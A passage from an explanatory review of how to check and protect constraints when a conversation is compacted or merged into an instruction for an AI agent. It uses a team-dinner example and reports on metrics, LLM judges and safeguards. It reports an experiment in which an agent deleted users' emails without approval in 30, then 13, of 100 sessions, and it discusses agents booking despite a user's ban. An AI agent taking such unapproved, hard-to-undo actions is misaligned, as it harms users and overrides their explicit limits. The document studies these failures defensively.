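The faulty dinner instruction reads well, and a reader cannot tell from its wording that the private room was the assistant's idea or that a ban on booking is missing. A person or a model can find such errors only by comparing the instruction with the dialogue one condition at a time.

### Matching two lists

The basic check has three steps:

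1. Using only the dialogue, list the live constraints (those still in force at the end) and the message that supports each one.
2. Using only the merged instruction, list the conditions it contains.
3. Match the two lists. A live constraint without a match is lost, and a condition without a match is stale or invented.

Writing each list without looking at the other text is safer, because a checker who has just read "with a private room" may look for a message that justifies it. When Salle and colleagues measured losses in SWE-chat, they gave the model that extracted the constraints only the conversation before compaction, and they gave the judge only the summary and the list of constraints.

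For the faulty dinner instruction, the lists match up like this:

| Live constraint | Supporting message | Faulty instruction |
|---|---|---|
| March | User's first | "in March" |
| 15 people | User's fourth | "for 15" |
| Under 50 dollars each | User's second | "under 50 dollars a head" |
| Two vegans | User's third | "with vegan options" |
| No booking before the user approves a list | User's third | Missing |
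| Nearer than 40 minutes | User's fourth, with the assistant's list | Missing |
| None | Assistant's suggestion | "Italian" |
| None | Assistant's offer | "private room" |

Let D again be the set of live constraints, M the set of conditions in the merged instruction, and |D ∩ M| the number of matches. Precision is the share of the instruction's conditions that the dialogue supports. Recall is the share of live constraints that the instruction contains, which is the same thing as retention. F1 combines them, and is low if either one is low:

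precision = |D ∩ M| / |M|

recall = |D ∩ M| / |D|

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Four of the instruction's six conditions match four of the six live constraints, so precision, recall and F1 are all 4/6, or 0.67.

These figures depend on two judgement calls. "With vegan options" omits the number of vegans. A checker who gave it half credit would get 3.5/6, or 0.58, for both precision and recall. A checker could also decide that the user had accepted Italian food by discussing the Italian places on the list. That would make seven live constraints and five matches, raising precision to 0.83 and recall to 0.71.

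The change from planning to booking needs a separate entry, because an agent could satisfy every matched condition while doing something the user had forbidden. Counting the task as one more condition would lower precision and recall only from 0.67 to 0.57.

### Why severity needs its own score

Suppose a better rewriter produces this:

> Plan a team dinner in March for 15 people, two of them vegan, for under 50 dollars each, at a restaurant less than 40 minutes away.

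The merged instruction omits only the ban on booking. The five conditions it includes are all correct, so precision is 1.00, recall is 5/6 and F1 is 0.91. The table compares this merge with others that each contain a single error.

| Merged instruction | Precision | Recall | F1 | What could happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loses only the ban on booking | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.91 | The agent books without approval |
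| Loses only the month | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.91 | The agent asks for a date or checks the wrong ones |
| Adds only the private room | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.92 | The agent rules out suitable restaurants |

The three F1 scores are nearly the same, but only the first error could cost the user a deposit, so a checker can also give each error a severity level based on what might happen if the next model acted on it. Level 1 could be something the user can fix with one message, level 2 a worse result or wasted work, and level 3 an action that is hard to undo. The checker should report the worst level beside F1 instead of including it in an average, where several correct details could outweigh an unauthorised booking.

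The level also depends on what the next model can do. Omitting the ban is a level 3 error if that model has access to a reservation system. If it can only search, the omission does no harm until someone passes the instruction on.

Some researchers already use weights or pass marks to deal with unequal errors. *ARGUS* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) grades simulated users on four aspects of their behaviour, such as whether they follow their instructions. A conversation passes on an aspect only if it passes every check for that aspect, so good behaviour elsewhere can't make up for a violation.

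Hao, Yu and You (2025), in *Beyond Facts*, use weights. They study what they call intent hallucination, in which a model's answer leaves out part of the user's request or responds to something that isn't in it. Their constraint score divides the conditions in a request into mandatory, important and optional groups. Let n_g be the number of conditions in group g, s_g the number that the answer satisfies, and α_g the weight of the group. The score runs from 0 to 10:

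score = 10 × Σ α_g s_g / Σ α_g n_g

Place, time, subject and action are mandatory, quantities and qualifiers are important, and everything else is optional. Hao and colleagues give exclusions as an example of optional information.

A ban on booking is an exclusion, so it would probably end up in the group with the least weight. With illustrative weights of 3, 2 and 1, the dinner's four mandatory conditions (the distance, the month, the dinner itself and the planning), three important ones (the headcount, the price and the vegans) and one optional one (the ban) add up to 12 + 6 + 1 = 19. A merge that lost only the ban would score 10 × 18/19, or 9.5, and one that lost only the month would score 8.4. Hao and colleagues treat 9 or more as strong adherence, so only the merge that lost the ban would pass, although it is the more dangerous of the two.

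The constraint score was designed for answers to a single request, and nobody in that study used it on merged instructions. It is a weighted form of recall that counts only conditions from the original request, so adding a private room would not lower the score.

Hao and colleagues compared the score with human grades for 1,000 answers. The mean squared error was 0.50, compared with 4.72 when a model simply rated each answer from 1 to 10. But the human graders also checked each condition and calculated the same kind of score. The comparison therefore supports checking conditions one by one, but gives little evidence about whether the weights reflect what matters to users.

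### Other ways to compare the texts

Researchers who build booking systems usually report joint goal accuracy, which is the share of turns on which every slot in the system's record is correct. If S_t is the correct record after turn t, Ŝ_t is the system's record and T is the number of turns, then:

joint goal accuracy = (1/T) × (number of turns where Ŝ_t = S_t)

For a single merged instruction, this gives 1 if everything is right and 0 otherwise. The faulty dinner instruction and the one that lost only the month would both get 0.

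*Faithfulness metric fusion* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) lists two common criticisms of the measure. It can reject a correct value because the wording differs, and an early mistake can make later turns count as wrong too. Suppose a tracker misses the price limit in the user's second message and never recovers it. Its record is then wrong after three of the user's four messages, so its accuracy is 25%. A tracker that misses only the distance, in the last message, gets 75%, even though both final records lack exactly one constraint.

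Joint goal accuracy also can't detect the loss of a constraint for which the schema has no slot, such as the ban on booking.

Measures that compare wording don't need slots, but they are a poor substitute. Some count shared sequences of words, while others compare numerical representations of meaning. Malin and colleagues report that word-sequence measures often agree only weakly with human judgement, partly because they treat synonyms as different. A worse problem here is that instructions with different meanings can have nearly the same wording. "Book it once I've approved the list" and "Book it, I've approved the list" differ by one word, but only the first requires the agent to wait for approval.

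An entailment test determines whether one text must be true if another is. To use it on an instruction, the checker first turns each condition into a statement, such as "The user wants a restaurant for 15 people." The checker must then run the test in both directions. A condition in the instruction is unsupported if the dialogue doesn't entail it, and a live constraint from the dialogue has been lost or weakened if the instruction doesn't entail it.

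Entailment has to be tested in both directions. If the user asked for "less than 40 minutes away" and the merged instruction says "less than 20 minutes away", the instruction entails the user's limit, so a test for lost constraints would accept it. Only a test of whether the dialogue entails the instruction would show that the user never asked for the stricter limit. If the instruction says "with vegan options" but omits the number the user gave, the dialogue still entails it, so only the test for lost constraints would detect the omission.

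Entailment is less useful for catching stale constraints. A model that checked "about 12 people" against the user's second message alone would find it fully supported. The model has to check against the whole conversation and recognize that the later number replaced the earlier one. The instruction also shouldn't entail everything in the dialogue, which includes rejected options and withdrawn wishes, so the checker still needs the list of live constraints.

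Another method is to answer the same questions from both texts and compare the answers:

| Question | Answer from the dialogue | Answer from the faulty instruction |
|---|---|---|
| How many people are coming? | 15 | 15 |
| Can the assistant book now? | No | Yes |
| How far away can the restaurant be? | Less than 40 minutes | Not stated |
| Does it need a private room? | No | Yes |

This is good at revealing differences that would affect what an agent does, such as the change from planning to booking, but it can find only the errors that someone asks about. A checker needs questions written from both the merged instruction and the user's messages, because the first set would probably miss the ban and the second would probably miss the private room.

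The easiest test is to trace every name and number in the instruction back to a message. Software can do much of this without a language model. In the faulty instruction, it would find 15, 50 and March in the user's messages but "Italian" only in the assistant's, so "Italian" is worth checking.

Tracing doesn't show whether a value still applies, since 12 also appears in the user's messages. It would miss the private room unless it also covered ordinary phrases. It also can't find anything the instruction leaves out. A strict version that accepted only the user's words would also reject the 40 minutes, which came from the assistant's list.

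### Using the original of a sharded request

With a sharded request, the checker has the original instruction as a reference before the conversation starts. That instruction contains everything the simulated user is supposed to reveal, so each missing or added condition should be easy to identify.

The comparison assumes that the simulated user says what it is supposed to say. Zheng and colleagues tested several kinds of simulated user on customer-service tasks in a shop. The standard kind invented something in 16.1% of conversations, failed to complete its goals in 18.5% and broke a rule it was given in 44.8%. Their own system, which keeps a list of unfinished goals, reduced these rates to 11.5%, 10.6% and 21.7%.

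Sharded conversations leave less room for such mistakes, because the simulated user only has to choose a piece and reword it. But a faithful merge will lose points for omitting a condition that the user never mentioned, and it will seem to have invented any detail that the user added. The checker should therefore compare the merge with the transcript as well as the original instruction.

A successful conversation doesn't prove that the simulated user behaved properly either. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, between 48.1% and 60.6% of successful conversations with the other simulated users contained at least one violation by the user. Some users made the task easier by giving away information too early or accepting whatever the assistant offered.

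Sharded requests also contain nothing like the changed headcount, the unanswered offers or the ban on booking in the dinner conversation, so a rewriter could reproduce every sharded request perfectly and still mishandle them.

### Testing what the next model does

The next model may ignore a constraint that the merged instruction contains, or satisfy one that the instruction omits. Checking the text for constraints therefore measures retention but not compliance, which can only be measured by running the model.

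In CONPACT, Wang and colleagues do this with multiple-choice questions that describe a situation and offer two responses, only one of which obeys the constraint. A model can choose correctly without knowing the constraint, so they also need to know how often that happens. They define effective retention as:

ER = (c_comp − c_full) / (c_ub − c_full)

Here c_comp is compliance when the model works from the summary. The baseline, c_full, is compliance when the model works from a full history that never included the constraint. The upper bound, c_ub, is compliance when the researchers add the constraint after the summary, just before the question.

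For tool-use histories that gpt-oss-120b summarised with Anthropic's prompt, the results were:

| What the model received | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Full history without the constraint | 46.1% |
| Full history with the constraint | 65.1% |
| Summary of the history with the constraint | 58.5% |
| Summary with the constraint added after it | 98.3% |

Effective retention is therefore:

(58.5 − 46.1) / (98.3 − 46.1) = 12.4 / 52.2 = 23.8%

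Subtracting the baseline from the 58.5% compliance rate shows that most of the correct choices would have happened anyway, so the rate does not mean that the summary preserved more than half of the constraints' effect.

Wang and colleagues describe an effective retention of 1 as lossless, but the upper bound is a stricter standard than the original conversation. Replacing c_comp in the formula with the 65.1% from the full history gives only 36.4%, because the model often failed to apply a constraint from the start of a long history even though nothing had been removed. A low score therefore reflects both what the summary lost and the upper bound's advantage of having the constraint stated immediately before it matters.

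When Qwen3-30B-A3B answered the questions, compliance was higher with the summary (59.8%) than with the full history (45.7%). Comparing the summary with the full history measures the effect of compaction, while comparing it with the upper bound measures the room for improvement. Both comparisons are useful for a merged instruction.

A small positive score for effective retention may not mean that a method kept any constraints. LLMLingua-2 kept none of the constraints in tool-use histories, yet its effective retention was 7.5%. Shortening the history may have changed the model's choices in ways unrelated to the constraints.

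Measured retention also depends on the form of the test. Wang and colleagues tested six constraints both with multiple-choice questions and by letting the model write a reply or call a tool. Effective retention was 11.2% with multiple-choice questions and 5.5% when the model responded freely. Listing "show the draft first" as a possible answer may itself prompt the model to be careful.

Their test on constraints from real GitHub issues shows why the baseline is necessary. The methods lost most of the constraints, but compliance was still between 80.2% and 85.7%. The agents might usually have chosen the right answer without the constraints, so compliance alone can't show whether losing them mattered. Wang and colleagues couldn't calculate effective retention here, because the agents had seen the constraints while working and every version of the history was influenced by them.

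A developer could test the dinner instruction in the same way by running the agent many times in a simulated reservation system and counting how often it waits for approval. The runs would use the merged instruction as written, then one version without the ban and another with the ban at the end. A few successful runs wouldn't be enough, because the inbox agent also waited in most sessions after losing its instruction.

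Checking only the final result of a task can also miss a broken rule. Salle and colleagues rescored runs on two benchmarks, giving zero to any run that violated the rules. The ordinary scores stayed within 0.07 of the average for each task regardless of how often the agent compacted its context. The adjusted scores fell from 0.03 below average in runs without compaction to 0.28 below in runs with 32 or more compactions. This shows that the ordinary scores could not have revealed the violations, but it doesn't prove that compaction caused them, because runs with more compactions were also longer and violations were few.

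In RECAP, Mitra and colleagues use a plan preference test, which judges an instruction by the plan it leads to rather than the final result. The test can't distinguish between two instructions that lead to equally good plans, even if only one contains a ban that will matter later.

The dialogues therefore need to be difficult enough for the plans to differ. On 70 conversations based on an older dataset of vague requests, people called at least two thirds of the comparisons a tie, regardless of conversation length. On conversations generated for RECAP's preliminary test, only about a fifth were ties.

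Mitra and colleagues also measured structural differences between plans by counting the changes needed to turn one into another. The plans from the summary and the detailed rewrite differed most, by an average of 6.44 changes. This shows that the wording affected the plans, but a large difference doesn't show which plan is right.

### How reliable the judges are

Matching lists by hand is slow, so most of these studies have a language model do it. Its reliability depends on what the researchers ask it to judge.

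Simple agreement can be misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. If a summary keeps four out of five constraints, two judges who say "kept" most of the time will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With p_o for the observed agreement and p_e for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

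| Question for the judge | Judges compared | Cases | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the summary contain the planted constraint? (CONPACT) | GPT-5.4 and a person | 50 | 100% | 1.00 |
| The same question | GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1,985 | 98.5% | 0.93 |
| Does the summary state each rule? (ProgramBench) | Claude Sonnet 5 and a person | 110 | – | 0.80–0.96 |
| Did the summary keep the user's constraint? (SWE-chat) | Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 269 | 88.8% | 0.68 |
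| Which plan is better, or is it a tie? (RECAP) | Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and the majority of three people | 80 | 65% | – |

The judges did best on the narrowest question, whether a text contains one known sentence in any wording. Real users' constraints are harder to check, because a summary may only imply them. Choosing the better plan is harder still, because the judge has to weigh several qualities at once.

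In SWE-chat, changing the judge from Claude Sonnet 5 to GPT-5.6 Sol raised the estimated loss rate from 19% to 24.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol marked 22 constraints as dropped that Claude Sonnet 5 had marked as kept, and eight as kept that Claude Sonnet 5 had marked as dropped. Feature requirements were lost least often with either judge, but whether process instructions or scope exclusions were lost most often depended on the judge. The broad pattern is therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

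The RECAP judge agreed with people on 65% of the test pairs, up from 45% for GPT-4.1 before fine-tuning, so the training helped. But people had called 58% of the original plan comparisons a tie. If the test pairs had a similar share of ties, a judge that always answered "tie" would have agreed with people about 58% of the time. The fine-tuned judge probably wasn't just answering "tie", because its F1 score, which penalises giving only one answer, was also 0.65.

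The judge agreed with the majority vote on 65% of only 80 pairs, so its true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 75%. On Mitra and colleagues' test conversations, pairs of human annotators gave the same answer as each other 75.4% of the time on average. The two figures aren't directly comparable, but the disagreement between people suggests that part of the problem is the question itself. A judge this unreliable can help compare two rewriters over hundreds of conversations if its errors don't favour one of them, but its verdict on a single merged instruction is weak evidence.

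Judges can also make errors mainly in one direction. Malin and colleagues cite several studies in which language models too readily labeled texts faithful. Salle and colleagues found the same tendency on ProgramBench, even though they had told the judge to count a rule as dropped unless the summary explicitly stated it. In 16 of 21 disagreements with a person, the judge marked a rule as kept and the person marked it as dropped. But the model that rated answers from 1 to 10 for Hao and colleagues was harsher than people.

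A lenient judge distorts low scores the most. Let R be the true recall, and suppose the judge recognises every constraint that is present but also accepts a share b of the missing ones. The measured recall is then:

R_measured = R + b(1 − R)

If b is 10%, a rewriter with a true recall of 80% appears to have a recall of 82%, but one with a true recall of 10% appears to have 19%, almost twice its true recall.

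Asking narrow questions reduces this risk. The judges in CONPACT and on ProgramBench decided only whether the text stated a rule, not whether the agent had obeyed it. On ProgramBench, the judge also had to search the whole summary and give evidence before reaching a verdict. For the dinner, "Does this instruction say that the assistant must wait for approval before booking?" is a better question than "Is this a good summary of the conversation?"

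### Errors in the reference list

Even a perfect judge gives the wrong score if the list of live constraints is wrong. The table shows how one mistake in the list changes precision and recall for three dinner instructions.

| Reference list | Correct instruction | Instruction that loses only the ban | Faulty instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.83 | 0.67 / 0.67 |
| Leaves out the ban | 0.83 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.67 / 0.80 |
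| Adds the private room | 1.00 / 0.86 | 1.00 / 0.71 | 0.83 / 0.71 |

If the list leaves out the ban, the instruction that omits it gets a perfect score, while the correct instruction scores lower because the ban counts as an invented constraint. If the list wrongly includes the private room, the faulty instruction gains points for including it.

Such mistakes are most harmful when the list and the merged instruction share them. If the same model merges the conversation and extracts the constraints, it may overlook a short remark both times, and the score then won't reflect the omission. Using a different model for the list should help, although two models can still misread an ambiguous message in the same way.

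The measured loss rate also depends on the rules for extracting constraints. Salle and colleagues told their model to favour precision over quantity and to support every constraint with the user's exact words. These rules exclude the assistant's suggestions, but probably also some constraints that users expressed indirectly. If summaries tend to lose those constraints too, the true loss rate in SWE-chat is higher than measured. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 worked from the same 269 constraints, so this uncertainty doesn't affect the difference between 19% and 24.5%.

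Wang and colleagues began collecting GitHub constraints by searching for phrases such as "don't", "never" and "out of scope". Of the 126 constraints they kept, 89 came from paragraphs with a negation such as "don't" or "cannot". In the dinner conversation, the same search would find only the message with the ban on booking and miss the headcount, the price limit and the complaint about distance. Keyword search suits a study of side constraints, but it isn't reliable for listing everything to check a merged instruction against.

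Their later steps are a better example for such a list. Two language models examined each candidate independently, and a third settled disagreements. Software checked that every extracted constraint was an exact quotation from the source, and the researchers then reviewed the list themselves. The quotation check confirms that someone wrote the words, but a person or a model still has to decide whether the constraint applies.

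The way a checker divides constraints can also change the score. "Don't book anything until I've seen the list" could count as one constraint or as two (a ban on booking and a request to see a list). Counting it as two would lower the faulty instruction's recall from 4/6 to 4/7. Scores are comparable only if they all use the same rule for dividing constraints.

Some disagreements have no clear answer, such as whether Italian food is a live constraint, so the checker can calculate the score both ways. The faulty instruction has an F1 of 0.77 if Italian food counts and 0.67 if it doesn't. If one rewriter beats another by less than that difference, the lead may come from how the checker read one message.

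## Preventing errors before the system acts

Checking the merged instruction finds errors after the rewriter has made them. A developer can also make errors less likely, or keep them from causing harm, by changing what happens between the conversation and the system's first action.

### Storing constraints apart from the summary

Wang and colleagues tried the simplest way to stop a summariser from dropping constraints, which is to ask it to keep them. On their chat histories, retention stayed below 40%, but compliance on the multiple-choice questions rose from about 55% to 71.2% with one summariser and 65.5% with the other.

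They had more success when they stopped relying on the summariser to preserve constraints. After every user message, a small model (Qwen3.5-9B) decides whether the message contains a side constraint. If it does, the model writes the constraint as one sentence, copies the user's words as evidence and adds both to a list outside the conversation. At compaction, the software attaches the list to the summary. The summariser never rewrites the list, so repeated compaction can't alter it.

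This extractor receives the new message, the assistant's message just before it and the existing list. It uses the assistant's message only to interpret phrases such as "do that going forward", which should keep the assistant's own proposals off the list. Its prompt has it check whether each instruction would still apply if the user asked an unrelated question several turns later, and it leaves out any that are doubtful.

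| History | Constraint in the summary | Constraint on the list | Compliance with the summary alone | Compliance with the list added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 1.1% | 90.3% | 53.9% | 93.4% |
| Tool use | 11.6% | 93.7% | 54.4% | 96.2% |
| Research | 5.4% | 95.1% | 53.7% | 96.3% |

These are averages over the six methods that Wang and colleagues tested on histories of 100,000 tokens. The extractor adds little time. It took 0.03 seconds on a research history, which has one user message, and up to 12.93 seconds on a chat history with about 257 user messages, or roughly a twentieth of a second per message.

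The test favors the extractor, though. The planted constraints began with "For the rest of this session", which practically answers the question in the extractor's prompt. "Don't book anything until I've seen the list" lacks that opening, so an extractor that discards doubtful cases might treat it as part of the current task. This instruction is also an action constraint, the type the extractor found least often (88.2% on average and 82.7% in chat). The researchers measured only whether the planted constraint was on the extractor's list, not how many other sentences the extractor wrongly added.

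A bigger gap is that Wang and colleagues describe no step for changing or deleting a constraint when the user revises or withdraws it. The extractor consults the existing list only to avoid duplicates. If the dinner user approved a restaurant and wrote "Book it", the ban would stay on the list, and the agent might ask for approval again. That would be a nuisance, but keeping a permission the user has withdrawn would be dangerous. One of the 15 constraints in CONPACT is to run commands without asking for confirmation. If a user later reversed that instruction, the list would contain two contradictory entries, with nothing to show which one applies.

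The running records described earlier have operations for replacing and withdrawing constraints, and a developer could add them here. The software should then attach only the constraints still in force, since Varshney and Yadav's model followed withdrawn constraints more often when they were included in its input.

### Testing a summary before it replaces the history

Normally an agent pauses while a model writes the summary, then continues from the summary alone. If the summary is missing something, the agent's later steps won't reveal the gap, because they are all based on that summary. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by letting the agent keep working from the full history while the summariser runs.

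By the time the summary is ready, the agent has taken an average of 2.1 more steps in web research and 3.7 in software repair. These steps show what the agent needed from the history. A judge model compares them with the summary and gives two scores out of 10, one for whether the summary supports the same plan and one for whether it contains the facts the steps relied on. If the two scores average at least 7, the agent switches to the summary and the new steps. Otherwise, a model repairs the summary using the judge's diagnosis. If the repair fails, the system falls back on ordinary compaction.

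In one failure under ordinary compaction, an agent was supposed to remove calls to a function from one file and leave them in another. The summary turned this into an instruction to remove the function everywhere, and the agent broke the code. Given the full history, the correct next step was to leave the second file alone and start testing, so a judge that saw this step could have spotted that the summary contradicted it.

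Slipstream solved 2.6 to 8.8 percentage points more of the software tasks than ordinary compaction did, and 1.3 to 4.6 points more of the web research tasks. It also cut total running time by 11.3% to 39.7%, because the agent no longer had to wait for the summary. In a software test with one of the two models, Chen and colleagues removed the judge but kept the parallel summariser. Most of the time saving remained, but accuracy fell to about the level of ordinary compaction, so the accuracy gain came from the judge. The judge took less than 1% of the running time, but the hardware needs enough spare capacity to run the summariser alongside the agent.

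The judge can catch only errors that affect the agent's behaviour within those few steps. In software repair, 88% of the errors that changed the agent's behaviour did so within three steps, but some took more than six. The method also treats whatever the agent does with the full history as correct, so it can't fix a misunderstanding that began before compaction.

The judge has a more basic limitation when the constraint is a ban on booking, because it isn't given the user's messages. An agent that obeys the ban keeps searching for restaurants, and those searches need not mention booking. The judge would then pass a summary that omits the ban, unless the agent happened to write something like "I'll show the user the list first" in its reasoning. The judge would catch a missing headcount much more easily.

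Averaging the two scores can also hide a low one. A summary that scores 10 for the plan and 4 for the facts averages 7, so the judge accepts it, even though a 4 on its scale means key information is missing. To protect side constraints, a developer could also give the judge the user's constraints and reject any summary that omits one, whatever its average.

### Asking about gaps

A system can keep everything the user said and still lack a detail the user never gave, such as a date. *Tell Me More!* (Qian, He and colleagues, February 2024) puts a separate model between the user and the agent to deal with such gaps. If a user requests the best yoga class "in my city", the model asks which city and what "best" means. It asks about one thing at a time, usually with suggested answers, and then summarises the user's goal for the agent.

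The 2024 paper "Tell Me More!" introduces IN3, a benchmark of vague tasks, and a seven-billion-parameter model trained to ask users for missing details and summarize their answers. Across 108 test tasks with human users, the model's summaries contained 96.4% of what the users had said they wanted, after an average of 4.2 rounds of conversation. GPT-4's summaries contained all of it, after an average of 2.7 rounds. Even models from that period could therefore merge a short series of answers with few losses. But the users were mostly supplying missing details, which are easier to merge than corrections such as "Actually make it 15".

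Qian and colleagues also gave an agent either the vague request or the finished summary. With the summary, the share of unnecessary subtasks in the agent's plans fell from 22.2% to 1.9%. This comparison covered only ten tasks.

Later models could ask good questions too, but they rarely did. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, removed parts of complete requests that real people had sent to a commercial assistant. A request to summarise an article in five bullet points about its economic implications became "Help me work on this article". A simulated user knew the missing details and revealed each one only when the model asked about it. The table shows how often each model asked a question before answering.

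| Model | Goal made vague | Goal and details made vague | Complete request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.6% | 10.8% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.8% | 8.4% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.4% | 3.6% | – |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, prompted to ask | 38.4% | 47.2% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, trained to ask | 88.4% | 91.2% | 5.2% |

With the prompt, Qwen asked more questions but was not much better at telling when one was needed. When nothing was missing, it still asked a question about 43% of the time. The trained version was good at telling when to ask.

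For the training, a stronger model proposed several questions at each point in a conversation, and the researchers scored each one. Let n be the number of missing details that a question reveals, and V the average score of the conversations that follow it, after a penalty for length. With constants α and n_max, the reward for a useful question is:

r = α × min(n, n_max) + V

Training then compares each question with the alternatives at the same point:

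A = (r − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

The higher A is, the more strongly training pushes the model towards that question. V matters because a question that reveals two minor details may lead to a worse answer than one that establishes the user's goal.

On the vaguest requests, training raised the F1 score from 0.38 to 0.67. This score measures how well the final answer covered what the user wanted. But each question recovered only 0.87 missing items on average, so a request with several gaps needs several exchanges. Zhang and colleagues note that their simulated user always cooperates and never changes its preferences, so the gains with real people would probably be smaller.

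People seem willing to answer some questions. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a study of people using an agent called Magentic-UI, six participants welcomed its clarifying questions and wanted more. Two of the six preferred to get them all at once, rather than one at a time as in *Tell Me More!*. Opening questions could not have captured everything participants wanted, because seven changed their goals after seeing results, including five who added dishes once they had seen a menu.

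### Showing the merged instruction to the user

The user knows best what they meant, so the system could show them the merged instruction before acting on it. This adds one message, which takes a few seconds to read. However, the closest user studies, which are about recommendations and plans, suggest that people would miss many errors.

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave people everyday decisions with written requirements, such as a group dinner in Chicago with a budget per person, separate payments and seats at one table. In a pilot, 21 people each reviewed one response that broke a requirement, and only six noticed, even though the requirements were in the brief in front of them. The user planning the team dinner would have to remember their requirements or scroll back to find them.

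In the main experiment, half of the 180 participants first answered two clarifying questions. They felt better understood and were more satisfied with the responses, but they also spent less time reviewing them and more often accepted them unchanged, even when a response broke a requirement. They were especially likely to accept an error in a part of the task that a question had covered. For example, a question about how to install a smart lock could make them less likely to notice that the installation date was too late.

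Asking questions can therefore weaken the check that follows. Suppose the assistant asks the dinner user for the city and the date, then shows a merged instruction that includes both answers but omits the ban on booking. The user sees that the assistant listened and approves the instruction. An omission is probably even easier to overlook than the errors in this experiment, because there is no wrong sentence to notice.

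In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people work with an agent on tasks such as booking flights and paying off a credit card. Some could edit the agent's plan, some could approve or correct each action, and some could do both. Their involvement fixed some faulty plans and actions, but it didn't make them better at judging when to trust the result. *Plan-Then-Execute* suggests that plausible plans misled people. Taking part also demanded more mental effort, and on some tasks people's edits made the plan worse. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, so its error rate is a poor guide to current systems, but a newer model's mistakes may be just as plausible.

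Correcting one mistake may make the rest of the text look safer than it is. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), a preliminary study, found signs that refining a plan could raise people's trust in it without helping them evaluate it more accurately. A user who removed the private room from the dinner request might assume the rest was correct.

Besides a general "Does this look right?", the confirmation message can ask directly about the most serious condition, for example "Should I check with you before booking?" The user can answer that question without comparing two texts. The message could also show the user's own words beside each condition and mark anything that came from the assistant. An editable goal list, as in OnGoal, would let the user check the conditions throughout the conversation.

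### Marking unstated details as open

A rewriter that can't ask the user about a missing detail can still mark it as unspecified. In OpenAI's prompt sequence for Deep Research, the clarifying prompt tells the model not to ask for anything unnecessary or already given, and the rewriting prompt tells it to mark any details still missing as open-ended.

For an agent that acts, the instruction should also say what to do about each gap. For the dinner, it could include these fields:

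| Detail | Entry in the merged instruction |
|---|---|
| City | Not stated. Ask before searching. |
| Date | Some time in March, not chosen yet. Ask before booking. |
| Cuisine | No requirement. |
| Private room | No requirement. |
| Permission to book | Not until the user approves a new list. |

The rewriter can correctly enter "no requirement" instead of "Italian" or "private room". The last row holds the ban, which would have no place in a form with fields only for the restaurant.

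None of the studies above tests this safeguard on its own. It requires little more than a longer instruction, but a wrong label can be worse than no label. Pi's compaction prompt has the summariser write "(none)" under constraints if the user mentioned none. If the summariser has overlooked the ban, the next model reads that there are no constraints and has less reason to ask about them.

### The safeguards applied to the dinner

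The table shows what each safeguard would probably do about the errors in the faulty dinner instruction. The first two columns assume the conversation is part of a longer session with compaction, since Slipstream and the extractor were built for such sessions.

| Error | Separate list | Slipstream | Clarifying questions | User confirmation | Open fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on booking missing | Caught if the extractor treats it as lasting | Missed unless the agent's next steps mention it | Missed | Easily missed without a direct question | Caught only if there is a field for it |
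| Distance limit missing | Missed, as part of the current task | Caught if the agent is comparing distances | Perhaps caught by a question about location | Easily missed | Caught only if there is a field for it |
| Private room added | Missed | Probably missed | Caught if the assistant asks about it | May be caught, since it is on the page | Probably prevented |
| "Book" instead of "plan" | Missed, though the ban would limit the harm | Probably caught | Missed | May be caught | Missed |
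| City and date absent | Missed | Missed | Caught | May be caught | Labelled but not filled |

Slipstream would probably miss the private room because its judge checks mainly for information that the agent needs but the summary lacks. The room is an extra condition, and it contradicts nothing in the agent's search if the search hasn't reached it yet. The separate list would omit the headcount, the budget and the distance because the extractor's prompt excludes instructions for the current task and one-off corrections. The list preserves side constraints and leaves the rest of the request to the summariser.

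### Why restating a constraint is not enough

These safeguards all aim to give the next model the right instructions, but the model may still disobey them. In the inbox experiment by Wang and colleagues, reminding the agent of the user's instruction cut the number of sessions with unapproved deletions from 30 in 100 to 13. The agent had received the instruction again in all 13, including one in which it deleted eight emails, so a missing instruction can't explain those failures.

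The reminder appeared only in the first message after compaction, and the agent could then work through up to 100,000 tokens of context. The user later sent messages such as "Keep going", which an agent could take as permission. Some summaries may also have weakened the reminder's effect, since at least one described the task as deleting emails. The experiment doesn't separate these possible causes.

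A long session also gives the agent many chances to break a rule. In the CONPACT test where the model could reply freely or call a tool, it obeyed 99.7% of the time when the constraint came right after the summary. If an agent had an independent 0.3% chance of breaking a rule at each of 50 decisions, it would break the rule at least once in about 14% of sessions (1 − 0.997⁵⁰). Real decisions aren't independent, but the calculation shows how an agent can comply almost perfectly on single questions and still fail in 13 of 100 sessions.

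The delete tool in the inbox experiment had no approval step, so the emails were protected only if the model followed its instructions. For actions that are hard to undo, the software itself can require approval. A study by He and colleagues used such a step in the versions where people supervised the agent's actions. The interface showed each proposed action on a card, and the agent acted only after the user clicked "Proceed" or specified a different action.

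A reservation system could do the same with a card showing the restaurant, the date, the number of guests and any deposit. The agent couldn't book a table unless the user clicked to approve it, even if the merged instruction had lost the ban or the agent had ignored it. The user could still approve the wrong restaurant. People who have to approve every search will probably stop reading the cards, so the software should ask only before actions such as booking, paying or deleting.
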